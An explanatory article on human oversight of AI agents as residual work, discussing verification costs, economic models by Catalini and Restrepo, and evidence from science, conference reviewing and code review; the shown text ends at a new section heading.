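# Human Oversight of AI as the Work That Remains After Automation

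## What overseeing AI consists of

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to keep an AI system's behaviour within acceptable limits. They decide what the system may attempt, permit or refuse particular actions, watch it run and check what it did. Researchers have studied similar work for decades in aviation, nuclear power and factories, where people supervise machines that do most of the operating. Oversight has lately become a question for labour economics too because of AI agents, which take a goal in ordinary language, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan using other software. If agents take over most of what clerks, programmers and analysts do, supervising them may be one of the main kinds of paid work left. Some economists expect this, while others expect machines to take over the supervising as well.

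*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role and train someone for it, so an employee who happens to spot a chatbot's mistake is not an overseer. For counting jobs, oversight work can be defined more simply as paid human work directed at an AI system's conduct or output.

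### Four activities, one invoice

A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers, a job a clerk used to do. The agent reads each emailed invoice, finds the matching purchase order and delivery record, compares the amounts and instructs the bank to pay.

Directing means setting the agent's goals and limits. The finance manager decides that the agent may pay any matched invoice up to $5,000 but may never change a supplier's bank details. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, calls this steering. Part of it is configuration, such as setting a spending budget or listing the folders the agent may open. The rest is guidance within those limits, such as telling the agent that one supplier always bills in two halves.

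Approving means permitting a particular action before it takes effect. For example, a $40,000 invoice stays in a queue until someone releases it. Monitoring means watching the agent as it runs, with the power to stop it. A member of the finance team might see six payments in an hour to a supplier that normally bills once a month, and halt the agent.

There is good reason to separate approving from real-time monitoring, although Passi and Singh treat approval stops as part of it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes an approval requirement as a gate and a power of veto as a switch. Large payments leave the company only if the approver signs off, while small payments leave unless the person monitoring them intervenes. On this account, a mandatory sign-off is still a gate even when it has become routine. Baum and Laux would reserve the legal term "human oversight" for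 the corrective role, the switch, but a company pays for both roles, so both belong in a count of jobs. The distinction also affects staffing, because payments that need approval stop when the approver goes home, whereas monitored payments continue without anyone watching. A company short of staff therefore has a motive to replace approval with monitoring.

Auditing means examining the record afterwards. Every quarter an internal auditor draws two hundred payments and reconstructs how the agent arrived at each one. Checking only the totals would be quicker, but it can miss errors in method, as a case from Passi and Singh's laboratory shows. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all, and the answer fell within tolerance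 because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The equivalent in accounts would be paying the correct sum against the wrong purchase order. This does no harm until the agent finds the right order unpaid and pays again.

Reconstructing how AI agents reached an answer is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

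The labour needed for the four activities also grows at different rates as the use of agents grows. Approving grows with the number of actions held for approval, and monitoring with the hours the agent runs. Auditing grows with the size of the sample, which the company chooses. Directing depends mostly on how many different jobs the agents do and how often the rules change. Under the same rules, ten times as many invoices would need about ten times as much approving, but perhaps no more directing.

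### Neighbouring kinds of work

Overseeing AI is different from using it as a tool, although the distinction is hard to maintain. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people do a job with the help of AI, from an oversight layer, where people supervise both those users and the AI. In their hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist who reads the scan with the tool's help is a user, while the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for changes in the tool's performance over time are overseers. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes a system's operator from its oversight personnel.

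Yet Gaube and colleagues also give a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report as an example of real-time oversight. The same person can be either a user or an overseer, and a workable test is who carries out the task. An accountant who asks a chatbot to rephrase a letter is still writing the letter, but an accountant whose agent pays the invoices is responsible for work the agent does. As agents do more by themselves, people move from using AI to overseeing it without changing jobs. Fortune (2026) describes the employee as turning from a user into the person responsible for directing and overseeing the agent.

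Producing training data is also separate from oversight. Baum and Laux point out that "human in the loop" can refer both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who can override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator's labels shape a later version of the system, but no pending hiring decision depends on them. The same work can also serve both purposes. A clerk's corrections to the invoice agent may end up as training material, though the company pays the clerk to correct the agent's work.

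Repair is the hardest case to classify. Gaube and colleagues list retraining and redesigning a system among the possible interventions, which would make much of AI engineering count as oversight. Under a narrower definition, oversight includes deciding that the agent must stop until someone fixes it, but not the repair itself, which is engineering. The narrower definition is safer for estimating employment, because the broader one would make oversight look like a large source of jobs simply by relabelling software engineers.

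### A task or an occupation

Oversight could become a task within other jobs or an occupation that people train for, apply for and hold. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the role typically falls to domain experts, who know the subject well enough to judge the output, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. In the invoice case, the domain expert is an accountant who spends an hour a day on the agent's queue. The oversight expert might never have worked in accounts and might supervise payment agents for thirty companies.

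There are precedents for oversight becoming part of most jobs and for it becoming a separate profession. Typing was once an occupation, but then nearly every office worker began to type, and typists' jobs disappeared even as the amount of typing grew. Checking a company's books became a profession with its own examinations.

A survey that counts job titles will miss oversight that people do as part of other jobs. The spread of oversight work is also weak evidence about whether jobs will survive. If one accountant with AI agents can do the work of five, that accountant may spend the whole day on oversight, but the other four will still have lost their jobs.

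### Two senses of "residual"

A residual occupation is work that people still do after machines have taken over most other tasks. Work can be residual because machines cannot do it well enough, or because they cost more than people do. Even if machines were better than people at everything, it could be more economical to use scarce computing power where its advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. Work can also be residual because society will not let machines do it, however capable they are. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems.

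The clerk who reviews the agent's payments may be there to catch errors or because the bank or the law requires a human signature. One way to tell is to ask whether the job would still exist if the agent never made a mistake. It would only if the signature is required.

Neither kind of job guarantees a good wage, and the two end in different ways. Jobs that exist because of the machines' shortcomings last until engineers fix those shortcomings or bring down the cost, and nobody has to decide to abolish them. Jobs that exist because of a prohibition can outlast any technical need for them, but a legislature can end them quickly. Better machines will weaken the case for prohibiting machine judges, for example, if people support it because they think human judges make fewer mistakes, but not if they believe that only a person should pass judgment on another person.

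Passi and Singh hold that agents will always need human oversight, because failure is an ordinary part of how agents work and better agents will still fail, though less often. This is a good argument for permanent oversight but a weaker one for always having humans do it, since something that fails less often than a person might do the checking.

### The economics in brief

Economists now usually analyse automation with task-based models, which treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assign each task to whichever of worker or machine does it at lower cost. On this view, automation rarely removes a whole job at once. It removes some tasks and changes the job that is left. According to work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), the expertise a job demands rises if the automated tasks were the least expert in the bundle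 and falls if they were the most expert. For example, a clerk's job becomes more skilled if an AI agent takes over the data entry and leaves the clerk the disputes and suspected frauds. It becomes less skilled if the agent takes the disputes too and leaves the clerk an "approve" button.

Whether workers gain from cheaper machines depends on whether the two are complements or substitutes. They are substitutes if, when machine work gets cheaper, a larger part of total spending goes to machines. They are complements if a larger part goes to people. A standard formula makes this exact. Let output be

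Y = [a·M^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where M is machine work, H is human work, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ (below 1, and not zero) measures how easily one replaces the other. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the ratio of human to machine income is

((1 − a)/a)·(H/M)^ρ.

If M grows while H stays fixed, the ratio rises when ρ is below zero, so people receive a growing share of the income, and it falls when ρ is above zero. The labour share is the part of an economy's total income that goes to workers' pay rather than to profits, rent and interest.

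Labour's share of the cost can rise without creating more work for people. Suppose that paying a thousand invoices takes $400 of computing and ten hours of checking at $40 an hour, so labour is half the cost. If computing falls to $40 and the checking stays the same, labour's share rises to 91%, but the company still buys only ten hours. It would buy more if cheaper processing led to more invoices, which is unlikely, though in software, cheaper production does seem to lead to much more software being made. If a second AI system can do the checks acceptably for $20, labour's share falls to zero.

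The argument that oversight will employ many people therefore depends on human checking complementing machine work and becoming scarce as machine work becomes abundant. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can assemble a research overview in minutes, but its value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. According to the article, this need for people might keep everyone employed or might just slow the gains from AI.

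### How far agents have come

By late 2026 agents can do a good deal of office work. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms and update customer records, and reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Models perform less consistently on whole pieces of professional work. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the best of these models. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of its six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, so people still have plenty to check.

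Many organisations have adopted AI agents, but few use them extensively. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in a McKinsey survey from August, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure stayed at 22% among smaller organisations. In a survey by the services firm Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*). Effects on employment were small at the start of the year. In the survey for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), nine in ten of nearly 6,000 executives saw no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. More recently, people at 58 companies that use Claude described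 few layoffs but reduced hiring, according to Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026).

Margondai and colleagues judge that the move toward oversight is so far barely visible in the wider labour market, but Anthropic is much further along. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, and that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Anthropic sells Claude and its staff feel pressure to use it for everything, so it is a poor guide to the average firm, but it may be a fair guide to what happens to people's time once agents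 do most of the execution.

Some job titles for this work have appeared. AlgeriaTech describes an "AI Agent Oversight Engineer", who tests agents, watches for changes in their behaviour, writes their escalation policies and samples their output. Ono's *What is the future of work?* proposes an "AI work architect" to decide what to delegate and an "AI steward" to accept, modify or reject the results, but acknowledges that both may turn out to be parts of existing jobs. At Anthropic, a team that wrote short text for the company's website handed the writing to AI this spring and moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

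That example covers only one team. Whether such work could employ a large share of people at a living wage depends on how much human attention agents will still need and how much of the checking machines can do. The people employed also might not control anything. For example, a clerk who releases four hundred payments a day works in oversight but might not stop an incorrect one.

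## Why checking could become the scarce human input

When computing gets cheaper, checking can become most of the cost of an agent's work, as in the invoice example. The supply of people who can check that work may then limit how much useful work agents do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a formal model around this idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can). They expect growth to depend on "human verification bandwidth", the amount of machine output that people can check. People would direct machines, verify the machines' work and answer for the results, or do work whose value nobody can measure.

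### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues rank every task in the economy by how hard it is to automate, from i = 0 to i = 1. An agent performs task i at a cost of

c_A = i/K_C,

where K_C stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. If K_C doubles, the cost of automating every task halves. Firms automate a task when c_A is below w, the wage they would otherwise pay a person.

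A person then has to establish whether the agent's output is right. This costs

c_H = w·t_fb/S_nm,

where t_fb is the delay before the truth about the output emerges and S_nm is the reviewer's experience. The delay is a few milliseconds when a program fails to compile and years when a fund invests in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting. A firm pays for the check only if c_H is below its verification budget, B, the most it will spend on making sure.

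Investment in chips can raise K_C quickly, but experience grows only as fast as people learn. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to decline as agents take over the routine work that trains beginners.

Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether each cost is above or below its limit. In the safe industrial zone, agents are cheaper than people and the firm can afford to check their output. In the runaway risk zone, agents are cheaper but checking costs more than the firm will pay. People still do the work in the other two zones, where agents cost too much. Results are easy to check in the human artisan zone, but in the pure tacit zone checking also costs too much.

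Suppose the wage and the budget are both 1, and reviewers have experience of 5. The table shows four tasks as K_C doubles from 0.5 to 1. The numbers and job descriptions are illustrative.

| Task | i | t_fb | c_H | c_A at K_C = 0.5 | Zone | c_A at K_C = 1 | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Safe industrial | 0.2 | Safe industrial |
| Grant a customer long-term credit | 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 | Runaway risk | 0.4 | Runaway risk |
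| Settle a dispute with a supplier | 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | Human artisan | 0.9 | Safe industrial |
| Choose a product to develop | 0.95 | 30 | 6 | 1.9 | Pure tacit | 0.95 | Runaway risk |

At K_C = 0.5, each of the four tasks falls in a different zone. At K_C = 1, agents are cheap enough to use for all four, although nothing about the people has changed. The firm can afford to have someone check the invoices and the dispute, but not the credit decision or the choice of product. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to use agents even for work they can't afford to check, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the damage.

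The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable for a person to check. In this example it rises from a quarter to a half. Catalini and colleagues sometimes use the same term for the fraction of automated tasks that people can afford to check, which here stays at a half. Cheaper computing cannot lower the verifiable share of all tasks, because a check that was affordable remains affordable. In the example, however, it increases the amount of unchecked work from one task to two. The verifiable share of all tasks can fall only if checking gets harder. If reviewers' experience dropped from 5 to 1.5, checking the supplier dispute would cost 1.33, and the firm could afford to check only the invoices.

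Under this formula, the credit decision would come within budget if reviewers had experience above 20, the delay fell below 5, or the firm were willing to spend more than 4. These changes might come from long training, monitoring that exposes bad loans sooner, or laws that make the firm pay for its mistakes.

### From a cost to a job

Nobody is hired to do checks that cost too much, so on this model the jobs in checking are in the safe industrial zone, where each check is cheap. The number of jobs depends on how many items agents produce and how long each takes to review, but the formula for the verifiable share includes neither quantity. Catalini and colleagues point out that someone who can judge one agent's output may be unable to keep up with a hundred agents. In their equations, however, once every task is cheap to automate, a hundredfold increase in agents' labour leaves the verifiable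 share unchanged, even if nobody spends an extra hour checking.

The cost c_H includes the reviewer's wage for the whole delay before an output proves right or wrong, not just for the hours spent checking, on the reasoning that whoever vouches for the output is at risk until then. If a fund manager approves an investment and learns eight years later whether it was wise, c_H includes eight years of wages, even though the manager did not spend eight years checking. A high cost to verify may therefore reflect risk more than labour, and a firm may prefer to insure against that risk rather than hire reviewers.

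A more questionable premise of the model is that only the verified part of agents' work adds to output. Unverified work drains resources to the extent that agents pursue something other than what people wanted, and it would add nothing even if agents were perfectly faithful to people's intentions. But a supplier who receives the correct payment is just as well off if nobody checked it. Firms will often accept unchecked output where errors are rare and cost them little, and better agents would weaken the case for paying a checker.

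### A constant share of income, by assumption

The model's prediction that scarce human capacity will remain valuable comes from its production function, the equation that relates inputs to output. Catalini and colleagues write output as

Y = A·K_G^φ·L_E^(1−φ),

where A is public knowledge, K_G is general capital and L_E is effective labour. Effective labour in turn combines two kinds of capacity:

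L_E = L_nm^(1−α)·L_m^α.

L_m is capacity for measurable work, which people and verified agents both supply. L_nm is human capacity for work that nobody can yet measure, and it equals the hours people spend on that work multiplied by their experience. The parameters α and φ are constants between 0 and 1. Economists call this type of equation Cobb-Douglas.

Suppose again that each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Substituting the second equation into the first gives L_nm an exponent of (1−α)(1−φ), so one more unit of it adds

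∂Y/∂L_nm = (1−α)(1−φ)·Y/L_nm.

Multiplying this by L_nm gives the total paid for unmeasured work, and dividing that total by Y gives its share of all income, (1−α)(1−φ). This share does not depend on the number of agents or the price of computing. Because the equation has the Cobb-Douglas form, the share stays constant however technology changes.

With α = 0.7 and φ = 1/3, unmeasured work receives a fifth of all income. If measurable capacity grows a thousandfold while everything else stays fixed, output and hourly pay for unmeasured work both rise about 25-fold, while pay for a unit of measurable work falls to about a fortieth of what it was. If people did all the measurable work at first, labour's share of income falls from two thirds towards one fifth as agents take over that work. So the share going to workers as a whole can fall sharply even in a model where the share going to unmeasured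 work is constant.

The result depends on how easily one kind of capacity replaces the other. Economists usually measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ), with ρ as introduced earlier. Cobb-Douglas fixes it at one (ρ = 0). If the elasticity is instead 0.5, with the same weights and equal starting amounts of each capacity, unmeasured work receives about 66.5% of all income after the same thousandfold increase. That is nearly everything that does not go to capital. With an elasticity of 2, it receives 0.9%.

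The elasticity also determines whether limited human checking capacity can cap output. It can when the elasticity is below one. At 0.5, in the example above, effective labour can never exceed 3.3 times its starting level, however many agents there are. Catalini and colleagues write that economic value will be "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth", but their production function has an elasticity of one, so more verified agent labour keeps raising output even if human capacity never grows.

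Catalini and colleagues defend the Cobb-Douglas form for capital and effective labour by citing the long-run stability of their income shares. They use the same form for measurable and unmeasured capacity because it is easy to work with, and they offer no such evidence for it, even though checkers' pay depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

### Unmeasured work is wider than oversight

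Oversight's share of income could change even if the share for unmeasured work stayed constant. Catalini and colleagues sometimes describe unmeasured work as steering and verifying agents, but they define it to include any task that people cannot yet measure successfully, such as decisions under deep uncertainty. They also expect people to earn a living from status, human connection and coordination. A founder choosing a market and a mediator calming two parties both do unmeasured work, possibly without overseeing any AI system. The fifth of income in the example is therefore an upper limit on the share for overseeing AI.

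Catalini and colleagues reclassify a verification process as execution if it becomes measurable. For example, a programmer who reads code to see whether it handles an empty file is doing unmeasured work, but an automated test for the same thing counts as measurable work, which agents can do. The scarcity of human checking is therefore partly a matter of definition, since any check a machine learns to do no longer counts as the scarce kind.

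α would presumably rise as more checks become measurable. If half the unmeasured work, by income, became measurable, 1 − α would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and unmeasured work's share of total income would fall from 20% to 10%. The model keeps α fixed, although Catalini and colleagues expect checks to keep becoming measurable, partly because experts' corrections become training data.

Catalini and colleagues also treat the wage w and the budget B as fixed, and do not work out how automation would change them. Yet w affects both when firms automate and how much checking costs. Suppose displaced workers pushed the wage down to 0.2 while K_C rose to 10. Agents would still be cheaper than people at all four tasks in the table, but checking the credit decision would cost 0.8 instead of 4, and only the choice of product would remain too expensive to check. Checking could instead become more expensive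 if experienced reviewers became scarce. A reviewer with twice the experience and three times the pay would cost 50% more per check. Catalini and colleagues discuss this possibility, which they call a "verification cost disease", but leave it out of the core model.

The single budget B is also a simplification, because a company would spend more on checking a $40,000 payment than a $40 one. Catalini and colleagues also do not set the model's parameters to match data. They use the model to explain how checking could become scarce, but do not estimate when that will happen or how many people would do the checking.

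### Scientists with more ideas than tests

Evidence from science fits part of the model. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three quarters a week. Checking reduces the benefit of AI, but most scientists still save considerable time.

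The stronger sign of a bottleneck is that about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science policymakers and funders. But much of this validation is laboratory work, and a technician who grows cells to test a hypothesis does the same job whether a person or an AI system proposed it. A shortage of experiments might therefore create jobs for technicians without creating many for overseers.

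The differences between fields match the role of delay in the model. As Hall notes, a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm its predicted function. The survey's participants came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. On average, the academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request demanded more expertise. This supports the idea that checking takes the most attention where it needs the most skilled people. The chat logs omit checks made outside the chat, such as in a textbook, so a third is probably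 too low an estimate of all checking.

### A conference that rations attention

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of the same pressure. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each attracted about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits, and there are 1,665 on STOC's public list. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, and each paper needs more than one reader. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

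STOC now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Reviewers need not watch it, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The video in effect gives reviewers a check that is much quicker than reading the proof, and it moves some of the work to authors.

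The three problems the organisers list are the volume of papers, a flood of mediocre ones and speakers who cannot answer basic questions. Wrong proofs are not among them. Reviewers may use language models to help validate correctness, though the organisers expect them to evaluate the work themselves. The scarce input at STOC thus seems to be experts' judgment of which correct results matter, along with the time to discuss them. This is close to what Catalini and colleagues mean by unmeasured work. But a shortage creates jobs only if someone is willing to pay to relieve it, and academics generally review for conferences without pay. STOC responded to its shortage by rationing submissions.

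### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Software had a checking stage long before AI agents. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. There, AI-assisted programming increased the burden on reviewers, who faced more and larger pull requests from programmers who took less responsibility for them. Using AI to review code was not associated with less difficulty in keeping up. The most overloaded teams may be the most likely to try AI review, so this result does not prove that it is useless.

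Figures from Meta suggest that the amount of code to review can grow quickly. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over a year, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% and the lines of code in each human-submitted change rose by 106%. If both figures applied to all changes, each developer would be producing about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Hiring or reassigning people to review may be unpopular, since Houck also cites research in which developers ideally wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on it.

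The most experienced people may do much of the extra checking. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares contributors to open-source projects before and after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After the launch, core contributors wrote less code relative to the others and reviewed more pull requests, across more projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that reviewers were open to AI-written changes in principle, but wanted a limited scope, an explanation, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for the code afterwards. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the author skipped. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than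 on human-written code. That increase per item is modest, so the number and size of the changes probably add more to reviewers' work.

It is less clear whether review is the main bottleneck. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest constraint on delivering software, though a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. Data on more than 100,000 developers suggest that most of the loss occurs between writing the code and submitting it, before a colleague begins the review. With agents that work alongside the programmer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%, according to IT Brew. Some of the drop may reflect programmers checking and discarding what the agent wrote, and some may reflect larger pull requests.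 MIT Sloan's account of the same research adds that downloads did not rise in line with app releases, and more reviewers will not help if customers do not want more apps.

The trend in review is also hard to establish. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written code. The earlier figure fits the runaway risk zone, since projects accepted code that nobody had checked, but the later one suggests that people can respond by checking more. However, whether agents' code received more or less independent review than people's code depended on whether the study counted the developer who had set the agent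 to work as a reviewer or as an author.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) rejects the premise that people need to do this work. It argues from existing studies that coding agents can already meet every purpose of human review at lower cost, and that requiring a person to inspect routine changes creates the bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues would object that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. But if *The End of Code Review* is right, reviewers are scarce because software teams require them, and the shortage would end if teams changed their rules.

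## Which parts of oversight machines could take over

The argument that oversight will remain human work has three premises: AI output needs checking, people have to do the checking, and the need for checking grows with the amount of output. If they hold, people will have more oversight work as agents produce more. All three premises need qualifying, and the most doubtful is that people have to do the checking.

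### How much checking the output needs

A check is worth buying if it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose 2% of an agent's payments are wrong, each wrong payment costs $300 to fix, and a reviewer catches 70% of them. Checking one payment then saves $4.20 on average (0.02 × 0.7 × $300), so a firm should be willing to spend $2 on it. If a better agent gets only 0.5% of payments wrong, the same check saves $1.05 and the firm should drop it. Firms would keep buying as many checks only if they gave the better agent work in which mistakes cost more. Many probably will, since automating such work often saves more too.

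The need for checks also doesn't always grow with output. A firm that wants to catch every bad payment has to examine every payment. If it only wants to know the error rate, a random sample will do, and the size of the sample hardly depends on how many payments there are. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e, 19 times out of 20, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96²·p(1 − p)/e²

payments. For a rate near 2% and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 750, whether the agent made a hundred thousand payments or a hundred million. A different kind of work needs its own sample, and so does a new version of the agent, but more of the same work doesn't.

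### Why growth would automate the bottlenecks

Where the need for checks does grow, it creates work for people only if machines can't do the checks more cheaply. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to labour if machines could do every kind of work. The amount of any kind of work, ω, that an economy gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L(ω) is the work people do, Q(ω) is the computing power (compute) that firms devote to it, and α(ω) is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that total compute grows without limit and that α(ω) eventually becomes finite for every kind of work. Enough compute can then replace anyone, including an overseer. The model therefore can't settle whether machines are able to check other machines, only what follows if they are.

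Restrepo divides work by whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if holding it fixed would either stop output from growing indefinitely or make the value of one more unit of that work rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while output grows indefinitely, and its value stays bounded. Restrepo's tentative examples of bottlenecks include energy production, science, policing and decision making, while hospitality, design, customer support and judicial work may be supplementary. Oversight resembles both kinds. Directing agents is a form of decision making and monitoring them is a little like policing, but ruling on the cases an agent can't settle is closer to judicial work.

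Catalini and colleagues expect checking to limit growth, which in effect makes it a bottleneck. In Restrepo's model, firms eventually automate every bottleneck, because scarcity raises the value of the human work until automating it is worthwhile. Suppose that people do all the checking and that a check worth $20 would take $500 of compute, so nobody automates it. Agents' output keeps growing while the number of checkers stays the same, so each further check becomes more valuable. Once a check is worth more than $500, firms gain by moving some compute from production to checking. Compute then supplies whatever extra checking the economy needs, and the price of a check stops rising.

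Restrepo argues that this is compatible with comparative advantage, the principle that a country that is better at producing everything still gains by leaving some goods to its trading partner. In his argument, a very large country can't leave a necessity entirely to a small one, which could never make enough of it. The large country has to produce some itself, and its own costs then set the price.

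In the same way, the cost of compute sets a ceiling on wages. Where people and machines do the same work, a person's pay settles at

W = A·α,

where A is the output from one more unit of compute and α now refers to the task, among those the person can do, that takes the most compute to replicate. If replacing an hour of a reviewer's time takes $30 of compute, no firm will pay the reviewer more than $30. People whose supplementary work firms leave to them earn less than the ceiling, because otherwise firms would automate that work too.

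Human oversight doesn't keep growing with output, because compute supplies the additional checking if checking is a bottleneck, and the economy can grow without more checking if it is supplementary.

Restrepo also derives an upper bound on labour's share of income. Let C be the compute needed to replicate everyone's work, counting each person at their most compute-hungry task, and let Q be the compute that machines supply. Labour's share can't exceed

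C/(Q + C).

If C is 10²⁶ operations per second, the bound is 50% when Q is also 10²⁶ and about 1% when Q reaches 10²⁸. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. At the low end, eight billion brains come to roughly 10²⁶, so the bound is now above 99.9%, too high to constrain anything. If compute doubled every year, the bound would fall to 50% in about 17 years and to 1% about seven years after that. These figures use the brain's compute as a stand-in for the compute an AI system needs to do the job. If an AI system needs only a thousandth as much as a brain, the bound would reach 50% in under seven years.

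Pay doesn't have to fall when labour's share of income does. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI, since workers who were earning less could go back to producing things the old way. This holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, because otherwise the workers would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. It also doesn't protect any particular occupation. Workers who can do something valuable that machines can't yet do earn a premium, and they lose it once machines can do all their tasks. If the speed of automation depends on progress in algorithms, the loss is sudden. Overseers might therefore be paid very well for some years and then take a large pay cut.

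### Objections to Restrepo's model

In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace all human work. They give the example of athletes, because spectators value the fact that a person is struggling and achieving something. Restrepo anticipates a version of this objection and replies that quantity can make up for a missing human touch. Few parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked empathy. This reply is persuasive where people want the result, as in medicine, but it doesn't answer the point about sport. Most checking is more like medicine than sport. A supplier, for example, wants to be paid the right amount and doesn't mind who confirmed it. Thompson and colleagues add that growth could still continue if machines could do a large enough subset of tasks. Some human work would then survive without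 becoming any more important to the economy.

They also question the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling every input doubles output. Restrepo applies it to consumers' welfare as well as to production, but people change what they buy as they get richer, for instance by spending more on health care and education. They might also want more assurance, such as second opinions and inspections. Spending on checking could then grow faster than income, but the money would go to human checkers only if customers insisted on them or if machines remained worse or more expensive.

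The most important objection for the next decade or two is that compute may stay too expensive. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, including many kinds of visual inspection. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at some of these tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Scarce materials such as rare earths could also limit growth.

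However, their evidence that some abilities need enormous amounts of compute is now out of date. They cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI score was then 16%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test.

### Machines that make the same mistakes

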